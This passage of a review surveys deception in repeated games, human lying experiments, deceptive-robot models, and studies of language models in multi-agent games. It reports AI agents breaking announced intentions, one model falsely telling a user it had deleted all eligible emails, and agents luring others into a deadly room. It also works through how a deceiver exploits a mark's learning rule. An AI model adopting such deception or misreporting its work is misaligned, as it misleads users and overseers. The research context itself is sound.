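In 212 cases, receivers had seen four truths in a row from either a human or a machine. In 57% of these, they trusted each message at least as much as the one before through all five rounds. In another 24%, their trust never fell through the fourth round but dropped in the fifth. The receivers who became wary in the fifth round earned an average of 695 points over the five rounds, while those whose trust never fell earned 615.

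Ettinger and Jehiel conclude that about a quarter of the subjects in each role were rational and the rest coarse. They picked that fraction to fit the senders' 28%, so the match there is not a test of the theory. The 24% of wary receivers is better evidence, because the same fraction had to fit a different group of people. They also varied the game:

| Sessions | Senders who told four truths, then lied | Standard equilibrium | Theory with one quarter rational |
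|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 14% | 27% |
| One machine in ten senders | 25% | 7.5% | 27% |
| Fifth round counts ten times | 19% | 18% | 27% |
| Receivers know senders' payoffs | 19% | 14% | 27% |
| Game ends after the fifth round | 5% | 14% | 27% |

The results are less favourable to the theory than the standard sessions suggest. When the fifth round counted ten times, the standard equilibrium came closer to the observed rate than the theory did. Ettinger and Jehiel stress instead that the equilibrium predicts a higher rate than in the standard sessions, whereas the rate fell. They acknowledge that neither theory explains the five-round game. Senders in that game seem to have lied more or less at random, which would produce four truths followed by a lie about 3% of the time.

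The trick also worked less well on people who had already encountered it. Each subject played the 20-round game five times. In the last two games of the standard sessions, 30% of receivers who had fallen victim to the trick, or at least faced it, became wary in the fifth round, compared with 3% of the others. When receivers knew the senders' payoffs, the figures were 60% and 17%, and the trick brought no clear advantage after the second game. Knowing what the other party wants seems to help people learn from a deception. Ettinger and Jehiel reply that in real life new, inexperienced people keep arriving, so the trick can keep working.

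### Counting past moves

A pool shark plays badly until somebody agrees to play for money. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a mark who expects the future to resemble the past. The mark counts how often the deceiver has made each move and, in the main version, chooses the move that would have earned the most in total against all those past moves. This method would be right if the deceiver drew every move from the same probability distribution.

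Ahmadi and colleagues call play honest if the deceiver announces a fixed set of probabilities and keeps to it. Randomising is therefore not deceptive in itself. The deception bonus is what the best deceptive plan earns beyond the best honest one over T rounds:

bonus = max Σ u(aₜ, bₜ) − T·h.

Here aₜ is the deceiver's move in round t, bₜ is the mark's response to the earlier counts, and u is the deceiver's payoff. The highest average payoff per round that the deceiver can get by announcing its move probabilities to a mark who best-responds is h.

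One of their small matrices amounts to the hiding game with a third option for the soldier, who can stay at his post for a tiny but certain gain:

| | Soldier searches area 1 | Soldier searches area 2 | Soldier stays at his post |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot hides in area 1** | robot −1, soldier 1 | robot 1, soldier −1 | robot 0, soldier just above 0 |
| **Robot hides in area 2** | robot 1, soldier −1 | robot −1, soldier 1 | robot 0, soldier just above 0 |

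The robot's best honest plan is to announce that it will choose at random, half and half. The soldier then stays at his post and the robot gets 0. But suppose the soldier goes by counts, and searches area 1 when he has nothing to go on. The robot can simply alternate:

| Round | Robot's past hiding places | Soldier's choice | Robot hides in | Robot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | area 1 | area 2 | 1 |
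| 2 | area 2 once | area 2 | area 1 | 1 |
| 3 | each area once | stays | area 2 | 0 |
| 4 | area 2 twice, area 1 once | area 2 | area 1 | 1 |
| 5 | each area twice | stays | area 2 | 0 |

The last two rounds then repeat indefinitely. The robot earns 51 in 100 rounds and 501 in 1,000, so the bonus grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The soldier goes wrong by treating a regular pattern as a series of random draws. His counts are accurate, and the robot sends no false signal. Some of the bonus doesn't depend on misleading him, since the robot earns its first point before there is any record, just by knowing where he will look first. A soldier who noticed the pattern would take the points back, though the matrix would be the same. Ahmadi and colleagues cite earlier work by Mansour and others that identifies learning rules that allow no bonus.

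In some games, the deceiver gets no bonus even against a mark who counts past moves. In one, the deceiver would get 10 if the mark chose action b, but the mark gets 1 from action a and 0 from b whatever the deceiver does. Action a is dominant, so no record of past moves can change the mark's choice.

Another of their games shows why the deceiver has to plan ahead. Action a always earns the deceiver nothing. Action b earns a large amount, say 10, if the mark makes one response, and 1 if the mark makes the other. The mark makes the response worth 10 only when the deceiver has played a more often than b. Playing b every time earns 1 per round, while alternating between a and b earns 10 every second round, or 5 on average. This resembles Vincent's sacrifice on the starters, but the deceiver could earn almost as much by announcing that it would play a just over half the time. An early sacrifice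 is therefore not enough to produce a deception bonus.

Finding the best plan can also be difficult for the deceiver. With three actions and 25 rounds, there are about 847 billion possible sequences of moves. Because the mark responds only to how many times the deceiver has taken each action, the deceiver can instead work through the 3,276 possible combinations of counts and record the best total for each. That is easy for a computer, but the work grows very quickly with the number of actions. In one game where the deceiver has only five actions, it has to make 12,900 preparatory moves before the mark will make the one response that gives the deceiver any payoff.

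Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for solving it would also solve a large class of problems for which no efficient method is known. Even getting within a fixed fraction of the best payoff is NP-hard, including in zero-sum games. The problem is easier if the opponent remembers only a limited number of recent moves. For games with few actions, they give a practical method that guarantees at least half the best payoff, provided the deceiver's payoffs are never negative.

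To see how large the bonus usually is, they generated 500 games for each setting, with random payoffs between −1 and 1. The average bonus stayed low when the two parties' payoffs were unrelated and was much larger in zero-sum games. It rose with the number of actions only in the zero-sum games, but grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds in both kinds of game.

These results give some support to Wagner and Arkin's view that deception belongs in situations of conflict. But the bonus also depends on how well the agent would do by being honest. When the parties share some interests, a deceiver can often do well by announcing its plans, so deception adds less.

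If the deceiver doesn't know the mark's learning rule, it can experiment. Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the deceiver has a list of possible rules that includes the correct one, and that the mark remembers only the last m moves. The deceiver works out a good sequence of 2m moves against each rule, then tries these sequences and increasingly repeats those that earn the most. Over many rounds, it earns at least half of what it could have earned by knowing the rule, minus a loss that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

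This guarantee requires a "blank" move that gives both parties 0 and that the deceiver can repeat until the mark has forgotten everything else. Few real opponents would forget in this way. A receiver in the Paris experiment, for example, would still remember a lie after any number of uneventful rounds.

### A pursuer who knows how each type behaves

In *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang and Zhu, 2019), the robots being deceived know much more about their opponents. Each robot has a type, such as its destination, that the others don't know. They do know which types are possible and how a robot of each type would act, so they watch its movements and update their beliefs about its type by Bayes' rule.

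In the main example, a drone (the evader) has 40 steps to reach one of two harbours, called Normandy and Calais. A second drone (the pursuer) tries to be close to it at the end but doesn't know which harbour it is heading for. The evader, whose real destination is Calais, first flies towards the midpoint between the harbours, then turns towards Calais about halfway through. Turning later would hide its destination for longer, but the evader would have to use much more control effort to arrive in time.

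After each step, the pursuer multiplies the odds of Calais by the ratio

probability of the observed move if the destination is Calais / probability of the same move if it is Normandy.

Suppose the pursuer starts by assigning a 10% probability to the evader heading for Calais, or odds of 1 to 9. While the evader flies down the middle, each move is about as likely whether or not it is heading for Calais, so the odds barely change. If each move after the turn is twice as likely from an evader heading for Calais, four moves bring the odds to 16 to 9, or 64%, and seven bring them to 128 to 9, or 93%.

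In Huang and Zhu's simulations, a pursuer that updated in this way ended up close to the evader whatever it had believed at the start. A more mistaken initial belief lowers the evader's costs if the pursuer never updates but raises them slightly if it does, so planting false intelligence beforehand helps the evader only against a pursuer that never updates.

The pursuer can also hide its type, meaning how agile it is. A less agile pursuer benefits from posing as an agile one, but an agile pursuer does not benefit from posing as less agile. A pretence lasts longer when the possible types are more alike. When the two possible pursuers were almost equally agile, the evader could not work out within 40 steps which one it faced. Similarly, a pursuer can tell harbours apart more easily when they are farther from each other.

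Even so, the evader does not work out that an ambiguous route is useful. Until the last step, Huang and Zhu penalise it about equally for its distance from each harbour, so it flies down the middle. In the version where the evader's penalties don't depend on the pursuer, it would fly the same route even if the pursuer already knew its destination. To keep the calculation manageable, they have each robot plan as though everyone's beliefs will stay the same, then plan again after every step. The evader therefore never calculates how its next move will affect the pursuer's beliefs, which is the main thing a deceiver needs to know.

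Huang and Zhu measure the overall effect of secrecy with the price of deception:

price = (weighted costs when all types are public + k) / (weighted costs when types are private + k),

where the designer chooses each robot's weight and the positive constant k. Despite the name, a high price is good, because a value above 1 means that secrecy lowered the combined cost. With equal weights, the price could exceed 1 in the drone example, and it changed little with the pursuer's initial belief or agility.

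A deceiver cannot use the price to decide whether to deceive. Suppose secrecy reduces the evader's cost from 60 to 40 and raises the pursuer's from 40 to 50. With equal weights and a negligible k, the price is 50/45, or 1.11. If the pursuer has 80% of the weight, the price is 44/48, or 0.92. The evader's cost falls by 20 in both cases. The price is more useful to somebody responsible for both robots, but only if the robots' costs are in comparable units.

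### One record, three predictions

In the Paris experiment, how strongly the mark expects a lie can depend on how he learns. Suppose a sender has told the truth four times and is about to report in the fifth round. The coarse receiver puts the chance of a lie at 10%. A mark who relies on counts has seen no lies, so he expects none. A mark who knows the senders' strategy, as Huang and Zhu's pursuer would, puts the chance at 80% if every human sender plans to lie in the fifth round. He learns nothing from the four truths, because machines and humans have behaved identically so far, so his estimate is simply the share of human senders.

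The sender's best plan depends on the receiver. Against the coarse receiver, it should save its lie for the most valuable round, because one lie permanently destroys his trust. If the receiver who counts believes a message whenever past truths outnumber past lies, he will believe the next four lies in a row, and the sender can then rebuild its record and start again. Against the receiver who knows the strategy, the expected lie earns only 5 × 0.2², or 0.2, while an unexpected truth would earn 3.2. The sender therefore has to be unpredictable, and in the standard equilibrium few senders wait until the fifth round to lie.

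All three models take the payoffs as given. Ettinger and Jehiel specify what control is worth to the employer and how much weight the fifth round has. Ahmadi and colleagues' deceiver needs to know its own payoffs and also the mark's, which it uses to predict how he will respond to the counts. Huang and Zhu fix the penalty for every movement, including the penalties that make the evader's route ambiguous.

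The modeller usually decides how the mark learns, too. Jehiel writes that nearly all applications of his theory so far have taken the grouping of situations as given, and he leaves it to future work to explain where the groupings come from. Huang and Zhu fix the use of Bayes' rule, the possible types and the pattern of random disturbances. Ahmadi and colleagues relax this assumption the most. Their deceiver can discover the mark's learning rule by trial and error, but someone must still supply a list of rules that includes the right one.

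## People and language models offered the same payoffs

In the models so far, a deceiver lies whenever they expect to gain by it. The economist Uri Gneezy showed in *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005) that people often don't lie for gain, even when an experimenter has told them exactly what payoffs the lie would bring. Researchers have since tested language models in comparable games.

### What a dollar's gain is worth

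Gneezy paired up students who never met. In each pair, the sender saw two ways of dividing some money, option A and option B. The receiver chose one without ever seeing the amounts, guided only by a message in which the sender claimed that one option would earn the receiver more. Option A was always better for the receiver and option B for the sender, so recommending B was a lie. Each treatment had 75 pairs.

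| Treatment | Option A | Option B | Senders who lied | Dictators who chose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sender $5, receiver $6 | sender $6, receiver $5 | 36% | 66% |
| 2 | sender $5, receiver $15 | sender $6, receiver $5 | 17% | 42% |
| 3 | sender $5, receiver $15 | sender $15, receiver $5 | 52% | 90% |

(The dictators were a separate group who chose between the same options directly, without sending a message.)

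Overall, 78% of receivers followed the message. A sender in the first treatment could therefore expect 0.78 × 6 + 0.22 × 5 = $5.78 from lying and $5.22 from telling the truth. Lying raised the expected payoff by 56 cents in the first two treatments and by $5.60 in the third. A sender who cared only about money would lie in all three if he expected more than half of receivers to follow his message. Of a group of senders Gneezy asked, 82% expected the receiver to follow it.

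The model of a money-maximising sender wrongly predicts both how often senders lie and what changes that rate. The first two treatments give the sender the same payoffs and differ only in the receiver's loss. When that loss rises from $1 to $10, the share of senders who lie falls by half.

Some of the honest messages may have been meant to deceive. The economist Matthias Sutter found in 2009 that some senders, like Kongming with his campfires, tell the truth because they expect the receiver to do the opposite. If 18% of Gneezy's senders expected not to be believed, this tactic could explain some of the truth-telling, but not most of it.

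Wagner and Arkin's rule does oddly well here. The sender's payoff depends entirely on the receiver's choice, so interdependence (α) is 1. If a lie gains the sender g and costs the receiver l, correspondence is

β = −2gl / (g² + l²),

which gives −1, −0.20 and −1 in the three treatments. With a threshold of −0.33, the rule recommends lying in the first and third and not in the second, where people lied least. But this is luck. The formula treats g and l alike, so β would also be −0.20 for a lie that gained the sender $10 and cost the receiver $1. The rule would forbid that lie, though it is probably the one that most people would find easiest to tell.

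### Two kinds of people, or many

Gneezy concluded that people weigh their own gain against the harm to the other party when they decide whether to lie. Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik replied in *Would I Lie to You?* (2009) that the data also fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the outcome of lying.

The dictators' choices can be used to check this. In the second treatment only 42% of them took option B for themselves, so most people apparently didn't want an extra dollar at that cost to somebody else. A sender who doesn't want option B has no reason to lie for it. Suppose that, whatever the amounts, 54% of people are willing to lie and the rest never do. Multiplying the dictators' percentages by 0.54 then predicts lying rates of 36%, 23% and 49%, against the 36%, 17% and 52% that Gneezy observed. With 75 senders in a treatment,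 the margin of error on the 17% is about 8 points, so the predicted 23% is consistent with it.

On this account, the amounts of money affect whether a person wants the outcome but have no further influence on whether she will lie to get it. No bonus would persuade someone who never lies to start. Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, tested this more directly by varying how much honesty cost. They rejected the division into people who never lie and people who lie whenever they prefer the outcome. People differed by degree in how much they would give up to stay truthful, and the same person's willingness varied with the situation.

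Across the wider literature, the stakes are only modestly associated with lying. *The Truth About Lies*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, combined 565 experiments covering 44,050 choices. About 51% of people lied in games like Gneezy's. Each extra dollar the sender stood to gain was associated with an increase of one percentage point in false messages, and each extra dollar the receiver stood to lose with a decrease of one point. Gneezy found an effect several times larger, with nine more dollars for the sender raising lying by 35 points between his second and third treatments.

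Several factors outside the payoff matrix had larger effects than a few dollars. In sender–receiver games, the rate of false messages was 26 points higher among participants recruited through Amazon's online labour market. It was 14 points lower in field experiments than in laboratories. Ethical reminders and being told that everyone else had cheated also had an effect. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the experiments being compared differed in many ways, and Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias in almost all their measures.

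They also found less lying in coin-flip experiments, where only about 30% of participants lied even though lying looks safer. Each participant tosses a coin in private and gets paid for reporting, say, heads. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, and other participants usually don't lose anything if someone does.

One possible reason is that a liar may look bad even if nobody can prove the lie. *Preferences for Truth-telling*, which combined 90 studies and added new experiments, found that people tell the truth mainly because they want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

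### Adding a cost of lying

The simplest way to bring such motives into a model is to subtract something from the payoff of a false message. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, wrote the sender's payoff as

U − k·C,

where U is what the sender gets from the receiver's decision, C is larger the further the message is from the truth, and k sets how much lying costs in general. The cost may come from a penalty after an audit, from the work of falsifying accounts, or from a plain dislike of lying.

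Take a job applicant whose skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The employer wants to give her a grade equal to her skill, and she wants a grade one full point higher than she deserves. Her payoff is

−(grade − skill − 1)² − k(claim − skill)².

If all applicants claim a skill of 1, the employer learns nothing from the claim and grades everyone 0.5, the average. He would take any lower claim as a sign of no skill and grade it 0.

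If the applicant's skill is 0 and she admits it, she gets a grade of 0 and a payoff of −1. If she claims 1, she gets a grade of 0.5, which is worth −0.25 to her, but lying lowers her payoff by k. She therefore lies when k is below 0.75 and tells the truth when it is above. For example, lying gives her −0.75 when k is 0.5, so she lies, and −1.25 when k is 1, so she tells the truth. The employer's payoffs and the value the applicant puts on each grade are the same in both cases.

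Doubling the cost doesn't make applicants honest in general. When k is 1, roughly the least skilled 9% make claims that reveal their true skill in equilibrium, while the other 91% still claim to be perfect. Even among the 9%, everybody with any skill exaggerates a little, because the employer expects exaggeration and would underestimate anyone who made an accurate claim. The employer isn't fooled by them, so there is a lot of lying here but little deception in Sobel's sense.

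A sender can also overestimate the gain from deception by misjudging the mark. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don’t People Lie More?*, had 276 students record a short video about a news event. Students could describe a real story or make one up. In some treatments they earned money only if a viewer believed the video, and in others the viewer's opinion did not affect their earnings. The table shows how many chose to make up a story.

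| | Same pay for true and false videos | Double pay for false videos |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid only if believed** | 6% | 33% |
| **Paid either way** | 10% | 81% |

Gneezy and Serra-Garcia attribute much of the gap between 33% and 81% to senders' mistaken belief that truth is more convincing. In an earlier experiment with 100 other students, senders expected viewers to believe 67% of true videos and 51% of false ones, but viewers actually believed 56% and 52%.

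The mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. If the payment for a true video is 1, a student with average beliefs expects 0.67 from telling the truth and 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 from lying, so lying still looks better by 0.35. When viewers' opinions don't affect the payment, lying is better by 1. A student who would pay 0.6 to avoid lying therefore tells the truth in the first case and lies in the second. That pattern requires both the lying cost and the uncertain reward, and the mistaken belief makes the reward look somewhat smaller than it is.

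### Given and effective payoffs

In Gneezy's first two treatments, the same lie brought senders the same gain, but they told it half as often in the second. An aversion to lying that depends only on the message can't explain this difference, so the senders must also have cared what happened to the receiver.

Interdependence theory has allowed for this since Kelley and Thibaut's 1978 book. They distinguish the given matrix, which lists what each party gets if it considers only its own immediate interests, from the effective matrix, which lists the payoffs the party acts on. A person may transform the first into the second by counting the other's payoff as partly her own, trying to come out ahead of the other, following a norm such as honesty, or considering how today's choice will affect later encounters.

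Suppose that in Wagner and Arkin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the mark adds the robot's payoff to its own at full value. Mutual cooperation is then worth 8 + 8 = 16 to the mark, mutual defection 4 + 4 = 8, and either mixed result 12 + 0 = 12. Cooperating is now the mark's dominant action, as it would be with any weight above one half on the robot's payoff. A robot that relied on the given matrix would expect the mark to defect, and might invent a penalty for defecting even though the mark would have cooperated without one.

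One objection to a theory of this kind is that it can fit any choice, because some transformation of the payoffs makes that choice optimal. Suppose a sender in Gneezy's third treatment tells the truth and gives up an expected $5.60. A theorist can say that she values the receiver's money more than her own, that she would give up more than $5.60 to avoid lying, or that she expected the receiver to disbelieve her. Her choice alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

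The complaint loses force when somebody commits to a transformation before looking at the results. Say that each person counts a dollar to the other as worth w dollars to herself, and that w stays the same from game to game. She then prefers option B in the first treatment if

6 + 5w > 5 + 6w,

which means that w is below 1. In the second treatment w has to be below 0.1. In the third it has to be below 1 again. So the same share of dictators should choose B in the first and third treatments. In fact 66% did in one and 90% in the other, a difference too large to put down to chance with about 50 people in each group. The simple version is wrong. One could rescue it by supposing that people choose more carelessly when only a dollar is at stake, but that adds another adjustable quantity, and with enough of those three percentages will fit any theory.

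Hurkens and Kartik's argument is a better example of how to use effective payoffs. They inferred people's preferences over the outcomes from the choices of the dictators, who had no opportunity to lie, and then needed only one more number to account for three rates of lying. Their account could easily have failed to fit those rates. Interdependence researchers can similarly measure how much a person cares about others by having her divide money with strangers before the main experiment.

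Another approach is to keep the payoffs fixed and change another factor thought to influence deception. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) did this with workers who could gain by coordinating on misleading reports. Rewording the misleading action so that it became an explicit lie substantially increased truthful reporting, and did so more than adding an option that made the misleading report a weakly worse choice on the payoffs. A model based only on money would have predicted no effect from the wording.

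Experiments have also shown that a single term for "honesty" may be too coarse. *Deception Aversion* (Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo, 2025) uses a game to separate a dislike of saying false things from a dislike of causing false beliefs. The two can conflict, since a sender who expects the literal truth to mislead may have to lie to inform the receiver. Many subjects lied to avoid deceiving, and the researchers estimate that 30% of people are averse to deception. A single penalty for lying would misdescribe these people, because it would lower the predicted chance that they send a false message when they prefer it to a misleading truth.

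Separate penalties can even work against each other. In the theoretical model of *Truth and Deception* (2026), a sender faces one penalty for departing from the literal meaning of the words and another for distorting the receiver's beliefs. Raising the first penalty makes the sender keep closer to the literal wording, but because language in this model is imprecise, this passes on more of that imprecision and can make the receiver's beliefs noisier.

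The objection therefore holds against an effective matrix reconstructed from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, but not against one measured separately. However, an agent that uses a measured matrix can't rely on the payoffs its designer wrote down, and has to find out about the particular party it is dealing with.

### Five language models at dinner

Language models allow a cleaner comparison than people do, because an experimenter can give different models the same instructions and have them play the same game many times. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five. Every prompt told the agent to make a strategic decision that would maximise its outcome.

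In each round, the agents first wrote a private plan for what they would do and say. They then announced their intended actions to the group, one after another. Next, they chose their actions in private and were free to depart from what they had announced. After seeing everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs, they rated the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5 and carried those ratings into the next round. A game lasted ten rounds, and Shi and colleagues ran each condition 20 times.

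They counted an announcement as broken whenever the action differed from it. When all five agents were the same model, the rates varied enormously between games:

| Model | A low rate | A high rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% in Weakest Link | 96.7% in Diner's Dilemma |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% in Weakest Link | 61.9% in Volunteer's Dilemma |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% in Tragedy of the Commons | 98.6% in El Farol Bar |

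In Weakest Link, everybody's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, so an agent gains by letting the others know what it will do. In Volunteer's Dilemma, one agent has to make a sacrifice or they all lose. In El Farol, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the group go, and in Tragedy of the Commons, fishing agents destroy the lake if they catch too much. The payoffs do help to predict behaviour, since all three models were honest, or became mostly honest over ten rounds, in Weakest Link, where their interests were closest.

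The payoffs fail as a guide in Diner's Dilemma. Five diners split the bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. In an example from the prompts, one diner orders the expensive dish and earns 6.8, while the other four earn 1.8 each. If everyone orders cheap, each gets 3, and if everyone orders expensive, each gets 2. These payoffs imply that the expensive dish is worth 5 more to the diner who orders it and adds 6 to the bill, of which that diner pays only 1.2.

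| | The other four order cheap | The other four order expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **You order cheap** | 3.0 | −1.8 |
| **You order expensive** | 6.8 | 2.0 |

Within a round, ordering expensive is the dominant action. It gains 3.8 whatever the others do, and the equilibrium payoff is 2.

The GPT agents behaved as this predicts. They announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned exactly 2.00. The Llama agents went against their announcements just as often, in 98.4% of cases, but they announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 on average.

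A Llama agent that had kept its word while the others behaved as usual would have earned 6.8. Breaking its word lowered the agent's payoff by 3.8 and raised each of the other diners' payoffs by 1.2, so it is hard to call this deception for gain. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts a misstated action as deception only if there is something to gain by misstating it. By that standard, the GPT agents at least had a motive, while the Llama agents had none. The two models' rates of broken promises, 97% and 98%, do not show this difference.

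Why Llama did this is unclear. In more than 96% of the broken announcements, the private plan had already described an action different from the one announced, so this wasn't a slip between promise and action. Shi and colleagues warn that the plans are generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. GPT-5.2, by contrast, had planned to break its word in only 4.5% of the cases where it did so in Volunteer's Dilemma.

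### When honesty changes and the payoffs don't

In groups that mixed Claude and GPT, every agent ordered the expensive dish in every round and earned 2.00. In the first round, about 90% of their announcements were false. By the fourth round, every agent truthfully announced that it would order the expensive dish, and their trust in one another had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0. The payoffs predict the orders but don't explain the change in announcements. Each agent does best to order the expensive dish whatever it hears, so by the criterion for when a lie pays, a false announcement gains nothing, but neither does a true one.

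Llama received lower payoffs than the other agents when it was grouped with GPT or Claude. One Llama among four GPT agents averaged 0.82, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, Llama averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. If the majority always ordered the expensive option, these averages mean that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. Llama did worse when it announced last, after receiving everyone else's announcements.

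Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments and adjusts to them, whereas GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. This fits the mixed groups, where Llama ordered the cheap dish after the others promised to. It fits the all-Llama groups less well, because every player announced the expensive dish and almost none acted as though the others meant it.

Only some models changed their behavior with experience. In Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents playing among themselves broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT agents in the same game broke more than 90% throughout. In Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT agents broke 10% in the first round and more than a third by the fifth, as they learned that another player would usually volunteer. The payoffs stayed fixed for all ten rounds, so they aren't enough on their own to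 predict how a model's behavior will change.

A companion study covers more models but only single rounds. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that nine models broke their promises in about 56.6% of scenarios, and that most of the models wrote nothing to show they knew they were doing so. The experimenters assigned the announcements in this study, so a model could easily overlook a promise it had not written. This may explain the apparent conflict with the private plans in the repeated games.

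### Newer models

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic in other settings. *Four Bridges* (2026) places several agents in a game where one of them knows which room is deadly. That agent behaved deceptively in 6% of runs when it was GPT-5.6 Terra and in 100% when it was Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Grok 4.6. The company that made a model did not reliably predict its rate of deception, which ranged from 6% to 90% among GPT models and from 59% to 100% among Claude models. Claude Opus 5 usually deceived by proposing the deadly room to another agent, while Grok 4.6 more often stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put somebody there.

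*AgentDecept* (2026) gives models tools and ordinary work under pressure, with no payoff matrix. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception. In one task it used up its quota before deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. GPT-6 Astra had few cases of deception, and Claude Opus 5 had none in the runs on which the judges reached a decision.

Claude Opus 5 therefore counts as always deceptive in one study and never deceptive in the other. This is partly because the studies count deception differently. *Four Bridges* includes luring and silence in a game with opponents, while *AgentDecept* mostly caught false reports to a user. Neither study repeats Diner's Dilemma, so they don't show whether the newer models would still promise the cheap dish and order the expensive one.

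## Learning the payoffs from interaction

A payoff matrix that predicts one party's choices can fail for another, as it did for the language models in Diner's Dilemma. An agent deciding whether to deceive somebody therefore has reason to find out what that particular mark wants. Wagner and Arkin's rule allows this, because the robot can fill in its models of itself and the mark from experience. *Creating and Using Matrix Representations of Social Interaction*, Wagner's 2009 conference paper about robots that work alongside people, describes how a robot can do this.

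### The interact-and-update algorithm

The robot keeps a partner model of each person it deals with. This contains features for recognising the person (height, hair colour, tools and so on), a list of the actions the person can take, and the person's payoff for each pair of actions. An encounter then goes as follows:

1. The robot retrieves the stored model that best matches the person's features. At first the only model is a copy of its own, so it assumes that a stranger can do what it can do and wants what it wants.
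2. It builds a payoff matrix, picks the action that could bring it the most, and predicts the partner's action and both payoffs.
3. It acts, then observes what the partner did and what each of them got.
4. If the partner's action was a surprise, the robot adds it to the model where necessary and records its payoff. If the robot predicted the action but not the payoff, it corrects the payoff. It also corrects its own payoffs.
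5. It deletes actions that the partner seldom takes.

Wagner tried this on a real robot with a person playing a firefighter, who preferred containing hazards to rescuing victims. The victims survived only if the robot and the firefighter worked on the same task. The robot first went to the victims because it assumed that the firefighter shared its preference for rescuing them. After one correction, it went to the hazard.

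In simulations, the robot met a doctor in five different environments, and four types of partner in a disaster area. Its models became steadily more accurate and matched the partners completely within 20 interactions, provided that a partner's payoff depended only on the partner's own action. Much of the improvement came after the eleventh interaction, when the robot began deleting actions that the partner hardly used. Where payoffs depended on both parties' actions, the recorded payoffs were only about 64% accurate after 20 interactions. (That is the figure in Wagner's text for the first experiment, though the graph gives 54%. The second experiment gave 63%.)

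The shortfall arises because, when a partner does something unexpected, the algorithm records the same payoff for that action against every action the robot could take. Suppose the robot in the hiding game is in area 1, and the soldier unexpectedly searches there and gets 18. The robot now assumes he would also get 18 for searching area 1 when it is in area 2, where the true payoff is 2. If the soldier later surprises the robot in area 2, it records 18 for that search too. In its model, the soldier then gets 18 wherever he searches and wherever the robot hides, so a false trail could make no difference to him. Correspondence (β) is 0 in this learned matrix but −1 in the true one. The robot can correct single entries later, but only when it has predicted the soldier's action.

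The algorithm also requires the robot to know its partner's payoff from each encounter. In the experiments, the robot asked its partner. Asking could work with a patient who can say whether an exercise hurts, but a soldier hunting the robot has no reason to answer honestly.

The partners in Wagner's experiments followed scripts and never changed their preferences. The algorithm will fail with someone who does change, because it corrects the payoff only for the action it has just observed. If the firefighter comes to prefer rescuing victims, the robot will record a high payoff for rescue when he next attempts one. The old high payoff for containing hazards will stay in the model until he contains another hazard, which he now has less reason to do, or until the robot deletes the action for disuse.

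Random behaviour causes similar trouble. When a simulated partner picked at random from all the partners' actions, the robot's list of those actions reached an accuracy of only 68%. Wagner expects limited success with people who randomise, as they do in some competitive games. This is a serious limitation for a robot meant to deceive, because both sides randomise in the equilibrium of the hiding game. The soldier's payoffs in that game never change, but the robot revises its estimate of them every time he does something it didn't expect.

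### How accurate the estimates have to be

Rough payoffs are often good enough. Wagner reports from earlier work that payoff matrices "degrade gracefully" as errors accumulate. An error affects a choice only if it changes which action comes out best, so overstating every payoff by 10 makes no difference.

The same is true when a deceiver predicts a mark's choice. In the original hiding game, the muddy tracks lowered the soldier's probability that the robot was in area 1 to 0.2, and he expected 14.8 from searching area 2. Finding the robot in area 1 is worth 18 to him, but the robot would have to estimate that value at more than 66 before it wrongly predicted that he would search there. If fainter tracks had lowered the probability only to 0.45, an estimate of 22 would have been enough to cause the same error. A deceiver therefore needs to know the mark's payoffs more accurately when its lie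 is less convincing.

Vorobeychik, Wellman and Singh (2007), in *Learning payoff functions in infinite games*, apply the same standard to games with too many possible actions to try them all. They start with a sample of plays and the resulting payoffs, taken from observation or simulation. They fit a curve to the sample and solve the game it describes. They then judge the solution by ε, the most that any player could gain in the real game by departing from the recommended strategy.

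One of Vorobeychik and colleagues' test cases is a sealed-bid auction. Two bidders each value an item at some amount between 0 and 1, bid a fixed fraction of that value, and pay their own bid if they win. In equilibrium, both bid half their value. Suppose the other bidder does so, and a learner has tried bidding a quarter, a half and three quarters of its value. By their formula, its average payoffs are 0.125, 0.167 and 0.106. A parabola through these three points peaks at a fraction of 0.48, and bidding that fraction earns only 0.0003 less than the best possible bid. The parabola is much less accurate for bidding the full value, where it gives a loss of 0.056 and the true payoff is 0, but this error doesn't affect which bid the learner chooses.

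Simple quadratic curves did well in this auction even with little data, while more flexible curves fitted noise in the sample. In a harder game, with five players bidding for time slots, Vorobeychik and colleagues used data on only five strategies. The recommendation from the quadratic fit had an ε of 0.0027, compared with 0.0238 for a method that considered only those five strategies. Prediction error on fresh data was a better guide than ε for choosing between fitted curves.

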